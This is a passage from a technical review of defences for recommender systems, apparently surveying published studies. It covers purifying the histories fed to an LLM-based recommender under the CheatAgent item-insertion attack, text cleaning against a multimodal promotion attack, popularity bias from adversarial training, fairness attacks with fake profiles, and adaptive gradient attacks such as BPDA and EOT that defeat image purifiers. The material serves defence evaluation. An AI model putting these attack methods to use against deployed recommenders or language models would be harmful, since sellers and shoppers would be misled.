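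*Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) introduces RETURN, a purifier that cleans a user's interaction history when the user asks for recommendations and leaves the language model unchanged. Its retrieval augmentation supplements what a model has learned with outside information, in this case which items other people choose together.

RETURN works in five steps:

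1. Count how often each pair of items occurs in other users' histories, with a separate table for each distance between them. Items next to each other go in one table, items two places apart in another, and so on.
2. Score each item in the user's history by how well it fits with the rest.
3. Draw a whole number $n$, usually 3 or 4, and select the $n$ items with the lowest scores.
4. Delete a selected item if its score is zero. Otherwise, replace it with the item that occurs most often with the rest of the history, giving more weight to items with high scores.
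5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to get ten cleaned histories, pass each one to the language model and combine the ten recommendation lists by voting.

The score in the second step is

$$A_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_{z}C_{iz}}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the number of times items $i$ and $j$ occur in other people's histories at the same distance as in this one, and the sum over $z$ covers every item that could occur at that distance from $i$.

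In an invented example, a user's history contains a tent, a sleeping bag, a lipstick and a camping stove, in that order. In other histories, the sleeping bag makes up 30% of the items next to the tent, the stove makes up 20% of the items three places away, and the lipstick never occurs two places away. The tent's score is 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.5. If the lipstick also never occurs at the same distance as in this history from the sleeping bag or the stove, its score is 0 and RETURN deletes it. If it had instead occurred two places from the tent once or twice, its score would be slightly above 0, and RETURN might replace it with a head torch.

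Replacement keeps the history long enough for the model to infer the user's tastes. However, a genuine purchase of a new product also scores zero, because nobody has yet bought that product with anything else.

### How well the purifier works

Ning and colleagues tested RETURN mainly on P5, a language-model recommender that refers to items by number. Sequential numbering gives nearby numbers to items that users choose one after another, while random numbering does not. The CheatAgent attack inserted three items into each test user's history.

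They compared RETURN with several simpler defences. Random deletion removes three items at random. Perplexity filtering removes the three items that a language model finds most surprising. Paraphrasing asks another language model to rewrite the prompt. Majority voting combines the recommendations from ten randomly shortened histories. The table shows the hit ratio in the top 5, in per cent:

| Condition | MovieLens, sequential | LastFM, sequential | Taobao, sequential | MovieLens, random | LastFM, random | Taobao, random |
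|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 21.16 | 4.04 | 14.20 | 10.58 | 1.28 | 16.43 |
| Attack, no defence | 6.46 | 1.38 | 8.63 | 4.21 | 1.01 | 10.12 |
| Attack, random deletion | 9.69 | 2.20 | 8.86 | 4.25 | 1.10 | 10.94 |
| Attack, perplexity filtering | 13.03 | 1.83 | 9.35 | 6.26 | 1.74 | 10.42 |
| Attack, paraphrasing | 6.27 | 1.83 | 8.11 | 4.39 | 1.28 | 9.45 |
| Attack, majority voting | 9.24 | 2.20 | 8.55 | 4.93 | 1.10 | 10.94 |
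| Attack, RETURN | 13.84 | 2.66 | 11.24 | 9.29 | 1.38 | 13.17 |
| No attack, RETURN | 16.75 | 3.76 | 10.06 | 9.44 | 1.56 | 12.39 |

RETURN did best under attack in five of the six tests. It restored about half of the lost accuracy in most of them and 80% on MovieLens with random numbering. Perplexity filtering came close to RETURN on MovieLens with sequential numbering but helped much less on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

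Perplexity filtering did better than RETURN on LastFM with random numbering, but that test is too small to show much. The LastFM figures are consistent with a test set of about 1,090 users, so the attack reduced the number of hits from 14 to 11, perplexity filtering raised it to 19, and RETURN raised it to 15.

Defences designed for ordinary text mostly failed. Paraphrasing the prompt sometimes gave worse results than leaving it unchanged, which Ning and colleagues attribute to a rewriting model that could not interpret item numbers. Splitting the prompt into different tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes, broke up the item numbers and lowered the hit ratio on Taobao to 0.16%. Telling the recommender to ignore noise in the history changed almost nothing.

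The co-occurrence counts matter most. With randomly generated counts, RETURN's hit ratio on MovieLens fell from 13.84% to 7.47%, close to the result with no defence. The hit ratio was 10.93% when RETURN deleted items without replacing any, and 11.85% when it used one cleaned history instead of ten. On Taobao, replacement made almost no difference. RETURN also helped against other attacks on LastFM and when CheatAgent inserted between one and five items, but none of these attackers knew about the purifier.

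RETURN needs plenty of data for its counts. When Ning and colleagues deleted 15% of the items in the histories it learned from, its hit ratio on LastFM dropped from 2.66% to 1.65%. Deleting 30% gave identical results on every measure, so one set of figures may be a copying error. Adding perturbations to those histories did not worsen its performance.

### The cost to users nobody has attacked

The last row of the table contradicts Ning and colleagues' conclusion that RETURN has "little impact" on users with clean histories. RETURN lowered the hit ratio by 21% on MovieLens with sequential numbering and by 25% on Taobao with random numbering.

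The loss makes sense because RETURN always selects a few items to delete or replace, even when the history contains no false ones. Every item it selects in a clean history is genuine, whereas most of those it selects in an attacked history with three false items may be false. This would also explain why RETURN did better on attacked Taobao histories than on clean ones. The clean Taobao result with sequential numbering is doubtful, though, because all four accuracy figures are identical to those under attack for the version of RETURN that uses only one cleaned history. They may have been copied from the wrong row.

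Cleaning every history makes sense only if attacks are common. On MovieLens with sequential numbering, RETURN raises the hit ratio by 7.38 percentage points for attacked users and lowers it by 4.41 for clean ones, so average accuracy improves only if more than 37% of histories contain false items. With random numbering, that share is 18% on MovieLens and 57% on Taobao. Few shops are likely to face attacks on that scale, so it would be better to run RETURN only on histories that another detector has flagged, or to change only items whose scores fall below a fixed threshold.

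Ning and colleagues also measured the time per recommendation on LastFM, which was 0.86 seconds with RETURN, compared with 0.30 for random deletion, 0.73 for perplexity filtering, 0.72 for majority voting and 1.23 for paraphrasing. Unlike a photo, which needs denoising only once, a history must be cleaned again for each request because it changes with every click.

### Cleaning titles and descriptions

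Text cleaning can act on the words themselves or on the vector that a language model computes from them. UAPD cleans the vector, applying diffusion purification to the output of the language model RoBERTa for an item's title. Working on a vector makes smoothing possible, but nobody can turn the cleaned vector back into a title to check what changed. *A Robust Recommender System Against Adversarial and Shilling Attacks* reports that UAPD beat earlier defences on both attacked text and attacked images.

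Simpler methods edit the words in item text. *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these methods and a fake-profile filter against an attack that uses interactions, text and images. The target was VIP5, a recommender that uses a language model to combine all three kinds of data. The attacker controlled 0.1% of the users, or about 39 accounts in an Amazon clothing dataset.

The fake-profile filter, AE Filter, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Guan and colleagues trained it on statistics from clean histories, such as their length, the share of distinct items and the popularity of those items. The filter removes accounts whose statistics it reconstructs badly. LexNorm converts text to lower case, strips punctuation, removes repeated words and limits the length. Freq-Rarity deletes words that are rare or absent in clean reviews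 and product data.

The table shows exposure, the share of test users with the promoted item in their list. "Few-shot" prompts included a few examples, and "zero-shot" prompts included none.

| Defence | Few-shot, top 5 | Few-shot, top 20 | Zero-shot, top 5 | Zero-shot, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.116 | 0.717 | 0.134 | 0.732 |
| AE Filter | 0.114 | 0.717 | 0.130 | 0.728 |
| LexNorm | 0.148 | 0.710 | 0.136 | 0.674 |
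| Freq-Rarity | 0.100 | 0.682 | 0.075 | 0.636 |

AE Filter had almost no effect. In the few-shot test, LexNorm lowered top-20 exposure only to 0.710 and Freq-Rarity only to 0.682, and LexNorm raised top-5 exposure. The best result was in the zero-shot test, where Freq-Rarity reduced top-5 exposure by 44%.

The top-20 figures probably overstate how many people would see the item in a real shop. With the attack but no defence, VIP5's hit ratio in the top 20 was 0.34. That is very high for a catalogue of 23,033 items and suggests that Guan and colleagues ranked each test item against a small sample. If the sample had about 100 items, ranking in its top 20 would correspond to ranking in the top fifth of the catalogue. In that case, the top-5 figures are closer to what shoppers would see, but still too high.

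These defences failed largely because they can't remove manipulation from inputs they don't inspect. AE Filter checks statistics of interaction histories, so an account with a normal history can still supply manipulated text and images. LexNorm and Freq-Rarity don't change images or interactions.

Guan and colleagues also tested a weaker version of the attack that left the text unaltered, and it still reached an exposure of 0.417 in the few-shot top 20. Even a perfect text cleaner might therefore only reduce exposure from 0.717 to around 0.42.

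LexNorm and Freq-Rarity fell far short even of that, so they evidently missed most of the text manipulation too. The altered descriptions shared about 95% of their words with the originals. Removing punctuation and rare words does little if the replacement words are common.

Guan and colleagues tested each filter separately and didn't test one that cleans images, so their results don't show whether combining a fake-profile filter, a text cleaner and an image denoiser would stop the attack. UAPD combines all three kinds of protection and reportedly kept accuracy near its normal level under several simultaneous attacks of realistic strength. However, that test predates VENOMREC, and a new one should measure exposure as well as accuracy.

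## Effects on diversity, coverage, novelty and popularity bias

A defence can also change which items people see even when nobody is attacking. The most detailed evidence concerns APR, which usually makes recommendations more accurate. Anelli and colleagues (2021) argue that it also favours popular items more strongly than plain BPR does. They count more than 15 articles that build new recommendation algorithms on APR, so if they are right, the problem probably extends well beyond the original model.

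### Why APR might favour popular items

The argument starts with the size of a training update. When BPR trains on a user $u$, a chosen item $i$ and another item $j$, the size of the update is proportional to

$$\omega_{uij} = 1-\sigma(\hat{x}_{ui}-\hat{x}_{uj})$$

This value is close to 0 if the chosen item already scores well above the other item and close to 1 if the chosen item scores well below it. APR adds a second update, weighted by $\lambda$. Its size, $\omega^{\text{adv}}_{uij}$, comes from the same formula applied to the perturbed embeddings.

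Ordinary updates soon become tiny. On Amazon purchases of groceries and tools, $\omega$ was below 0.01 for more than 85% of triples after a few epochs of BPR. Adversarial updates stayed large, with fewer than 10% of triples having an $\omega^{\text{adv}}$ below 0.1 even after 100 epochs of APR. For example, a score gap of 5 gives an $\omega$ of 0.007, but if the perturbation narrows the gap to 1, $\omega^{\text{adv}}$ is 0.269. With $\lambda$ = 1, the two updates together are then about 41 times as large as the ordinary one.

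The second step concerns which items these updates help. Each update raises the score of the chosen item and lowers the score of the other. Chosen items come from the purchase records, where popular items are common. BPR picks the other item at random from everything the user has not chosen, without regard to popularity. In the Amazon data, the most popular 20% of items account for 57.5% of interactions but only about 20% of the random picks. If all updates were the same size, 1,000 triples would have these effects:

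| | Times raised | Times lowered | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular items (20% of the catalogue) | 575 | 200 | +375 |
| Long-tail items (80% of the catalogue) | 425 | 800 | −375 |

Anelli and colleagues define the net update of a group of items $I_c$ as

$$\Omega(I_c) = \sum_{(u,i,j):\,i\in I_c}\big(\omega_{uij}+\omega^{\text{adv}}_{uij}\big) - \sum_{(u,i,j):\,j\in I_c}\big(\omega_{uij}+\omega^{\text{adv}}_{uij}\big)$$

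and expect it to be higher for popular items than for the long tail.

This doesn't follow from the counts alone, because updates differ in size. A model usually scores popular purchases further above a random item than it does obscure ones, so obscure purchases get larger updates, which can offset their smaller number. The counting argument also applies to plain BPR, so it isn't evidence that APR is worse.

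The perturbation may weaken this offsetting effect. Suppose the gap is 6 for a popular purchase and 3 for an obscure one, so the obscure purchase gets an update 19 times as large. If the perturbation lowers both gaps by 4, to 2 and −1, the obscure purchase's update is only 6 times as large. As the updates become more similar in size, their number matters more, and popular items get more of them. Anelli and colleagues don't make this argument, but it would explain why the adversarial term enlarges the imbalance.

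Their own evidence comes from measuring net updates during training. The average net update per item was large at the start of BPR training, shrank almost to nothing, and grew again when APR began. They call this the "wine-glass phenomenon" after the shape of the graph. Popular items had a positive net update throughout, and long-tail items had a negative one.

Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Every triple raises one item and lowers another by the same amount, so the totals for the two groups cancel. Because the long tail has four times as many items, its average per item must be a quarter as large. The plotted sums also leave out $\lambda$, which scales the actual adversarial updates. The graphs do show that popular items start gaining again under APR after BPR has almost stopped learning, but experiments are needed to show whether this changes the recommendations.

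### APR on five datasets

Anelli and colleagues tested matrix factorisation on Amazon and a small MovieLens dataset. Merra reports the same results in his thesis and adds three more datasets. The table compares BPR with APR on top-50 lists, with no attack:

| Dataset | Recall | Item coverage | Novelty | Long-tail share of lists | Long-tail share of interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 0.387 → 0.397 | 71.2% → 71.2% | 2.77 → 2.76 | 28.9% → 28.4% | 35.5% |
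| Last.fm | 0.015 → 0.016 | 20.0% → 18.1% | 4.82 → 4.76 | 0.9% → 0.7% | 21.1% |
| Amazon | 0.208 → 0.213 | 99.4% → 90.6% | 6.04 → 5.68 | 35.4% → 28.3% | 42.5% |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.275 → 0.285 | 76.2% → 70.8% | 2.86 → 2.68 | 18.2% → 14.1% | 34.9% |
| Yelp | 0.099 → 0.107 | 77.7% → 44.4% | 7.80 → 7.22 | 14.3% → 5.9% | 34.6% |

Novelty here is the average of $\log_2(1/p)$ over all recommended items, where $p$ is the share of users who have interacted with the item. Unlike EFD, it doesn't depend on whether the recommendation was a hit. If novelty falls by 1, the typical recommended item has twice as many users as before. The fall on Yelp means the typical recommended item has about 50% more users.

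BPR already gave long-tail items a smaller share of recommendations than their share of interactions, and APR reduced that share further on every dataset. The reduction was negligible on MovieLens 100K but severe on Yelp. With APR, about 190 more of Yelp's 25,677 users had their test item in the top 50, but roughly 8,600 businesses no longer appeared in any user's list.

Merra also reports separate hit rates for popular and long-tail test items. On Yelp, the rate rose from 15.5% to 17.5% for popular items and fell from 2.2% to 1.2% for long-tail items. On MovieLens 1M, it rose from 38.5% to 40.9% for popular films and fell from 11.1% to 10.0% for long-tail films. The long-tail hit rate stayed the same or fell on all five datasets, so the whole gain in recall came from popular items.

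The fall in long-tail share was statistically significant on all five datasets, but the rise in recall was significant only on MovieLens 1M and Yelp. Merra also chose the settings with the highest recall on the test data, from three learning rates for BPR and then 20 combinations of $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ for APR, so the reported gains in recall are probably slightly too high. Choosing for recall may also have made the bias look worse than necessary, because a less accurate setting might have kept a wider range of items.

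Coverage fell more on datasets where users had interacted with a smaller share of the catalogue. It fell by 43% on Yelp, the sparsest dataset, and did not fall on MovieLens 100K, the densest. The five datasets also differ in size and subject, so these results can't establish that sparsity is the cause. But a developer with sparse data has good reason to check coverage before adopting APR.

Merra's earlier experiment with top-10 lists had similar results. APR cut coverage by 38% on Last.fm and by 34% on MovieLens 1M, from 2,247 films to 1,486. Recommendations also became more concentrated. The entropy of the Last.fm lists fell from 11.35 to 9.98 bits, equivalent to going from about 2,600 equally recommended artists to about 1,000. EFD nevertheless rose from 0.514 to 0.599 because APR produced more hits, so a developer who relied on EFD alone would conclude that APR had helped people discover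 more music.

The gains on Last.fm were also uneven across users, with NDCG rising by 10% for the least active quarter and 30% for the most active.

One result on MovieLens 1M appears to contradict the popularity bias, but it is weak evidence either way. APR raised NDCG for the least popular quarter of films from 0.054 to 0.172. However, BPR scored 0.300 on the most popular quarter and only 0.045 overall, although popular films account for most interactions, so the group figures can't be ordinary averages of the same measure as the overall score.

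### Visual recommenders

In the 2020 menswear experiment, Anelli and colleagues measured coverage and the Gini index for visual recommenders. Their catalogue had 7,371 items, and each user received a list of 20. "Robust" and "free" refer to extractors with standard and free adversarial training. A higher value of 1 − Gini means a more even spread:

| Recommender and extractor | Recall, clean | EFD, clean | 1 − Gini, clean | Items shown, clean | Recall, PGD at 8/255 | Items shown, PGD at 8/255 |
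|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR, ordinary | 0.0127 | 0.0073 | 0.052 | 1,954 | 0.0126 | 1,951 |
| VBPR, robust | 0.0193 | 0.0112 | 0.049 | 1,826 | 0.0129 | 1,990 |
| VBPR, free | 0.0236 | 0.0125 | 0.033 | 1,184 | 0.0129 | 1,900 |
| AMR, ordinary | 0.0330 | 0.0171 | 0.027 | 1,586 | 0.0316 | 1,716 |
| AMR, robust | 0.0312 | 0.0151 | 0.004 | 224 | 0.0332 | 1,496 |
| AMR, free | 0.0317 | 0.0154 | 0.007 | 402 | 0.0331 | 1,420 |

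With the robust extractor, AMR's clean recall fell from 0.0330 to 0.0312, so about 44 fewer of the 24,379 users were shown their test item. The number of distinct items recommended fell from 1,586 to 224, which is 3% of the catalogue. On average, each of those 224 items appeared in 9% of users' lists. A developer who measured only accuracy might well accept the 5% loss in recall without noticing the fall in coverage.

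Recall can fail to reveal a loss of coverage for the same reason that it can fail to reveal an attack. If bestsellers account for most hits, a model can stop showing over a thousand other products and lose few hits. But the sellers of those products would lose all their exposure, and shoppers would all see much the same selection.

VBPR had the opposite problem. With the robust extractor, its recall rose by 52%, from 0.0127 to 0.0193, while its coverage fell by 7%, from 1,954 items to 1,826. EFD rose by 53%, almost the same as recall, so it did not reflect the drop in coverage.

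The extractor may not have caused the figure of 224, though, because that figure comes from the clean runs that looked unreliable in the section on altered photos. Comparing the extractors under the same attack may be safer. Under PGD, AMR showed 13% fewer items with the robust extractor than with the ordinary one, and VBPR showed 2% more. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, AMR showed 4% fewer and VBPR 2% more. If these runs are representative, robust extractors have only a small effect on coverage. The clean runs need to be repeated with several random seeds before a shop rejects a robust extractor because of the 224 figure.

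### Why higher coverage under attack is not a benefit

Anelli and colleagues observed that coverage generally improved under attack. They suggest that altered images add randomness, which may help long-tail products, including products similar to the altered ones. More products appear in the lists, but the recommendations aren't necessarily better.

With the ordinary extractor, PGD at 8/255 raised AMR's coverage from 1,586 items to 1,716 and spread recommendations slightly more evenly across items. The same attack increased the number of sandals per list more than fivefold, so some of the extra variety probably comes from the attacker's own products.

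Coverage can also rise because a model no longer recommends accurately. When Merra perturbed the embeddings of the undefended Last.fm model, the number of artists shown rose by 76% over the first 25 steps, from 6,220 to 10,928, while accuracy fell to chance level. With more steps, coverage dropped to 1,948, so the model showed a small set of artists that few users wanted. The factorisation machine in the menswear experiment, which did no better than chance, showed 7,367 of the 7,371 items even without an attack.

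A tester can avoid the first problem by excluding the promoted items when measuring coverage and long-tail share under attack, and the second by comparing coverage only between models with similar accuracy.

In the embedding test on Last.fm, FGSM perturbation reduced the number of artists shown from 6,220 to 5,645 with BPR and from 3,847 to 2,708 with APR. APR protected accuracy better, but it showed fewer artists to begin with and lost a larger share of them.

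### What image denoising changes

Yin and colleagues measured recommendation quality only with the hit ratio and NDCG, so their results don't show whether their denoiser changes the range of products. Merra's thesis does report this for AiD. It also fills a gap in the published AiD results by measuring accuracy on unaltered photos. The table shows top-20 lists with no attack:

| Dataset and measure | VBPR | VBPR with AiD | AMR | AMR with AiD |
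|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys & Girls, recall | 0.0337 | 0.0295 | 0.0316 | 0.0316 |
| Boys & Girls, coverage | 80.1% | 80.3% | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Boys & Girls, long-tail share | 40.4% | 40.8% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| Amazon Men, recall | 0.0144 | 0.0139 | 0.0081 | 0.0079 |
| Amazon Men, coverage | 59.4% | 58.6% | 40.4% | 56.3% |
| Amazon Men, long-tail share | 35.7% | 37.6% | 43.1% | 50.4% |
| Pinterest, recall | 0.0597 | 0.0479 | 0.0301 | 0.0289 |
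| Pinterest, coverage | 76.6% | 71.7% | 64.6% | 64.5% |
| Pinterest, long-tail share | 20.8% | 22.6% | 28.1% | 29.5% |

AiD usually changed coverage very little, except for AMR on Amazon Men, where coverage rose by 40%. Merra reports an average gain in top-20 coverage of 3.4%, but his table gives 5.2%, and without AMR on Amazon Men the average is a loss of 1.7%. Some of the coverage figures may also be unreliable, because two values for top-50 lists on Boys & Girls exceed 100% of the catalogue.

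Long-tail items gained a larger share of recommendations in five of the six comparisons. Merra regards this as a benefit, but it may partly reflect less precise recommendations. Random recommendations would give the long tail about 80% of the places, so any loss of precision tends to increase its share. On Pinterest, AiD raised VBPR's long-tail share by 9% but lowered its recall by 20%, and about 360 of the 30,375 users lost their hit. Merra suggests that Pinterest's images are harder to denoise than photos of clothes on a white background.

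Top-20 recall fell by an average of 7% across the six comparisons, more than the 2 to 3% loss Merra reports for accuracy overall. AiD therefore makes recommendations worse for users when nobody is attacking, at least on complex images. Merra measured these effects only on clean data, so the results don't show what happens to coverage when AiD cleans attacked photos.

The popularity bias measured for APR may not carry over to AMR. In the same table, AMR covered less of the catalogue than VBPR on all three datasets, as it did in the menswear experiment with the ordinary extractor. But its long-tail share was higher, especially on Amazon Men and Pinterest, so it concentrated on fewer items without favouring the most popular ones. Its recall was also about half of VBPR's on those two datasets, so it is hard to separate the effect of adversarial training from that of a poorly fitted model.

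### What filters and text cleaners might change

The previous section's results on preprocessing interaction histories and text cover accuracy, detection and the exposure of promoted items, so the likely effects on the range of recommendations are inferences from how the methods work.

A fake-profile filter may remove genuine users with unusual tastes, and the items they like depend heavily on their data. Suppose a filter removes 5% of all accounts. A bestseller with 2,000 buyers would lose about 100, which would hardly change its vector. An obscure record with 10 buyers could lose four if the filter flags their taste as suspicious, and the model would then have much less evidence for recommending the record to anyone else. Not every fall in long-tail share is harmful, however, because removing fake profiles that promote an obscure item should also lower that item's exposure.

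RETURN could also narrow recommendations by favouring popular items as replacements, because they occur alongside almost everything. A text cleaner that deletes rare words could remove the terms that distinguish a specialist product from an ordinary one.

A developer can test these ideas by running the filter on data with no known attack, retraining the recommender and comparing its coverage and long-tail share with those of the unfiltered model. A useful control is to remove the same number of accounts at random. If coverage falls much further with the filter than with random removal, the drop comes from which accounts the filter removes and not just from the loss of data.

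### Possible remedies

Merra lists several ways to reduce popularity bias in ordinary recommenders, but he did not test them with APR. Each method could make some attacks easier, because attackers often promote obscure items.

Developers can also re-rank the finished lists. The model scores items as usual, and a second step gives long-tail items a bonus or reserves some places for them. This needs no retraining, and the developer can adjust the bonus to trade accuracy for variety. But if an attacker is promoting a sandal that is a long-tail item, the sandal receives the bonus too.

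Another option is to change how training samples the item the user did not choose. If it sampled items in proportion to their popularity, popular items would be raised and lowered about equally often, which would remove the imbalance in the Amazon example. However, uniform sampling also holds down obscure items, because each of the 2,549 Amazon items is the unchosen item in about 30 triples per epoch. With popularity-based sampling, an item with five interactions would be the unchosen item only about five times, so the same few fake clicks could push it further up.

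A third approach adds a penalty to the training loss when scores correlate too strongly with popularity. Developers could also make the perturbation budget depend on popularity, for instance by using a smaller $\varepsilon$ for triples whose chosen item is popular. That would target the adversarial updates directly, but Merra and Anelli and colleagues don't test it. The personal budgets in VAT and PamaCF serve a different purpose, since they depend on the user's loss or vector length.

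Tuning APR's existing settings seems unlikely to solve the problem. Merra varied $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ and found that novelty was mostly lower than BPR's, and that accuracy and novelty improved under different settings. A developer can still set a minimum for coverage or long-tail share and choose the most accurate settings that meet it. If those settings are no more accurate than BPR, APR is worth using only if its protection outweighs its drawbacks.

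### Attacks on fairness

A loss of quality can also fall more heavily on one group of users, and an attacker may want exactly that. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, study fake profiles designed to widen the gap between men and women. They suggest that a competitor could use such an attack to damage a platform's reputation or cause it legal trouble. For groups $G_1$ and $G_2$ and an accuracy measure $F$, they define unfairness as

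$$\text{Unfair} = \left|\frac{1}{|G_1|}\sum_{u\in G_1}F(u) - \frac{1}{|G_2|}\sum_{u\in G_2}F(u)\right|$$

The attacker doesn't know the target model but has all or part of its interaction data, and uses that data to train a substitute. A reinforcement-learning program then builds each fake profile one item at a time and chooses the profile's registered gender. At regular intervals, the program retrains the substitute with the fake profiles and receives a reward equal to the gap in F1 score, an accuracy measure that combines precision and recall, so it learns which combinations of clicks and gender do the most harm.

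Wang and Ge report that the attack increased unfairness on two datasets, both in ordinary recommenders and in ones trained to be fair. The training loss for the fair models included a penalty for unequal performance. This penalty relies on gender labels, which the attacker can supply. Suppose a system has 100 women with an average accuracy of 0.20 and 100 men with an average of 0.30. Adding ten fake women with an accuracy of 1 would raise the women's average to 0.27 and shrink the apparent gap from 0.10 to 0.03 without improving any real woman's recommendations. The penalty would then do less to help real women.

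Like coverage, the unfairness measure can improve when recommendations get much worse. In Merra's embedding test on Last.fm, the undefended model's NDCG was 0.218 for men and 0.143 for women. After 150 steps of PGD, these fell to 0.004 and 0.006, and the gap almost disappeared. With APR, the figures were 0.260 and 0.188 before the attack and 0.097 and 0.061 after it. The gap under attack was larger with APR, but both groups received far better recommendations than without it.

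## Testing a defence against attackers who know about it

A test can try only some of the attacks that a threat model allows. If $R(a)$ is the accuracy that a defended recommender keeps under attack $a$, then

$$\min_{a\,\in\,\text{tested}} R(a)\;\ge\;\min_{a\,\in\,\text{allowed}} R(a)$$

A test result is only an upper bound on a defence's real level of protection, because trying more attacks can lower the measured figure but never raise it.

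Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that every defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works, and is restricted only by the threat model. They also recommend using the most harmful attack for each image before averaging the results. If two attacks each fool a system on a different half of the images, each attack alone suggests 50% robustness, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds every time.

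### Attacking through the preprocessing

A denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker who knows about it can compute gradients through both the denoiser and the feature extractor. Testing the defence only with attacks computed on the recommender alone may badly underestimate the harm such an attacker could do.

A shop's recommender might score a two-pixel photo as $3x_1 - 2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the pixel values. An attacker who ignores the defence raises $x_1$ by one step and lowers $x_2$ by one step, which adds 5 to the score. If the shop first blurs the photo by replacing both pixels with their average, the two changes cancel out and the blur seems to stop the attack completely. But the blurred photo's score equals the average of the two pixels, so an attacker who knows about the blur can raise both by one step and add 1 to the score. The blur therefore removes only 80% of the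 harm.

Some preprocessing also makes the gradient useless for an attacker, even though harmful perturbations still exist. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients and describe three causes, with a way around each:

- Rounding and JPEG compression aren't differentiable. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the attack stalls. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) uses the real preprocessing to compute the score but replaces it with a similar differentiable function, often one that leaves the image unchanged, to compute the gradient.
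- Random preprocessing gives a different gradient each time. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random draws, so the perturbation works for most of them.
- Preprocessing that runs a network many times can make gradients vanish or explode. The attacker can rewrite the problem in other variables or use BPDA to bypass the long computation.

### Random resizing and other transformations

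Athalye and colleagues tested nine image-classifier defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

One of the six was random resizing and padding, which Yin and colleagues later used in their recommender defence. It enlarged a 299 by 299 pixel photo to a random size and padded it with zeros to 331 by 331. The classifier kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack the defence's designers tried. They had thought an attack that accounted for more of the random choices was computationally impossible. EOT lowered the accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten of ten random draws.

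That defence failed completely even though it allowed 12,528 combinations of size and position. The version by Yin and colleagues allows only 819, so it is less random. It could still have a different effect on a recommender, but a shop needs to test it against EOT before relying on it.

Athalye and colleagues also defeated JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to make an image more typical. PixelDefend's accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

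The two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, when attackers could change each pixel value by up to about 8/255 of its range. The other form, which used one-step attacks for part of its training to reduce computation, kept only 15% when the limit was half as large. Adversarial training is easier to test reliably because it adds no preprocessing that could interfere with the attacker's gradients, but not every version of it is strong.

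### Diffusion purification under better attacks

Diffusion purification is a random process that runs a large network many times. Computing its exact gradient takes a lot of memory, so early tests used approximations. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead computed gradients directly, using fewer and longer denoising steps where memory ran out. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 images attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255. It includes DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion.

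| Purifier | Earlier gradient method | Direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

BPDA, the earlier method for the last three, is a poor choice for diffusion models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the usual form of BPDA assumes a defence leaves an image nearly unchanged. This is true of simple blurring and JPEG compression, but diffusion purifiers change even clean images substantially.

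*ADBM* (2024) reports 45.8% for DiffPure using full gradients, close to Lee and Kim's figure. But these tests judge each attacked image by a single random purification, and an attacker may be able to submit the same image more than once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single evaluation underestimates this risk. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of getting past the purifier, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89%.

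Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected errors in earlier gradient computations and counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications failed, and robustness dropped below 17.19%. *Keep It Real* (2025) found a similar worst-case figure of 14.1% in a small experiment on a purifier with nine diffusion steps. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites 16.8% from a test that controlled the randomness. These lower figures partly reflect a stricter standard for the defence, so they don't contradict the results of around 46%.

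Kassis and colleagues then classified several purified copies of each image and took a majority vote. This helped against ordinary attacks, but smooth perturbations that change neighbouring pixels together reduced robustness to about 0%. They also found that attacks designed for purifiers, such as *DiffAttack* (2023) and DiffHammer, did worse than standard attacks with correct gradients. A tester should therefore make sure to compute gradients correctly before trying more elaborate attacks.

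### Newer purifiers and adversarial training

Researchers continue to propose purifiers and test them more demandingly. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) combine denoised versions of an image from several noise levels. They report better accuracy than earlier purifiers under adaptive attacks that limit the largest pixel change, but find attacks that limit Euclidean distance harder to defend against. They also warn that leaving out part of the gradient can severely inflate results for purifiers that optimise the image. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reduces the memory needed for exact gradients by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them.

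Whether purification or adversarial training does better depends on the attack. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) found that adversarial training did better under PGD with EOT, while purification did better under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A defence should be judged by its worst result, and Lee and Kim found AutoAttack weaker than PGD with EOT against diffusion purifiers. This favours adversarial training for the kind of perturbation it was trained on. Wesego and Rooshenas describe adversarial training as the dominant practical defence, but note that its protection is tied to that kind of perturbation.

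These results show that a purifier can look strong only because it was tested against a weak attack. They come from image classifiers, so an accuracy of 0% doesn't measure how far a product would rise in a recommendation list.

### Which recommender defences have faced an informed attacker

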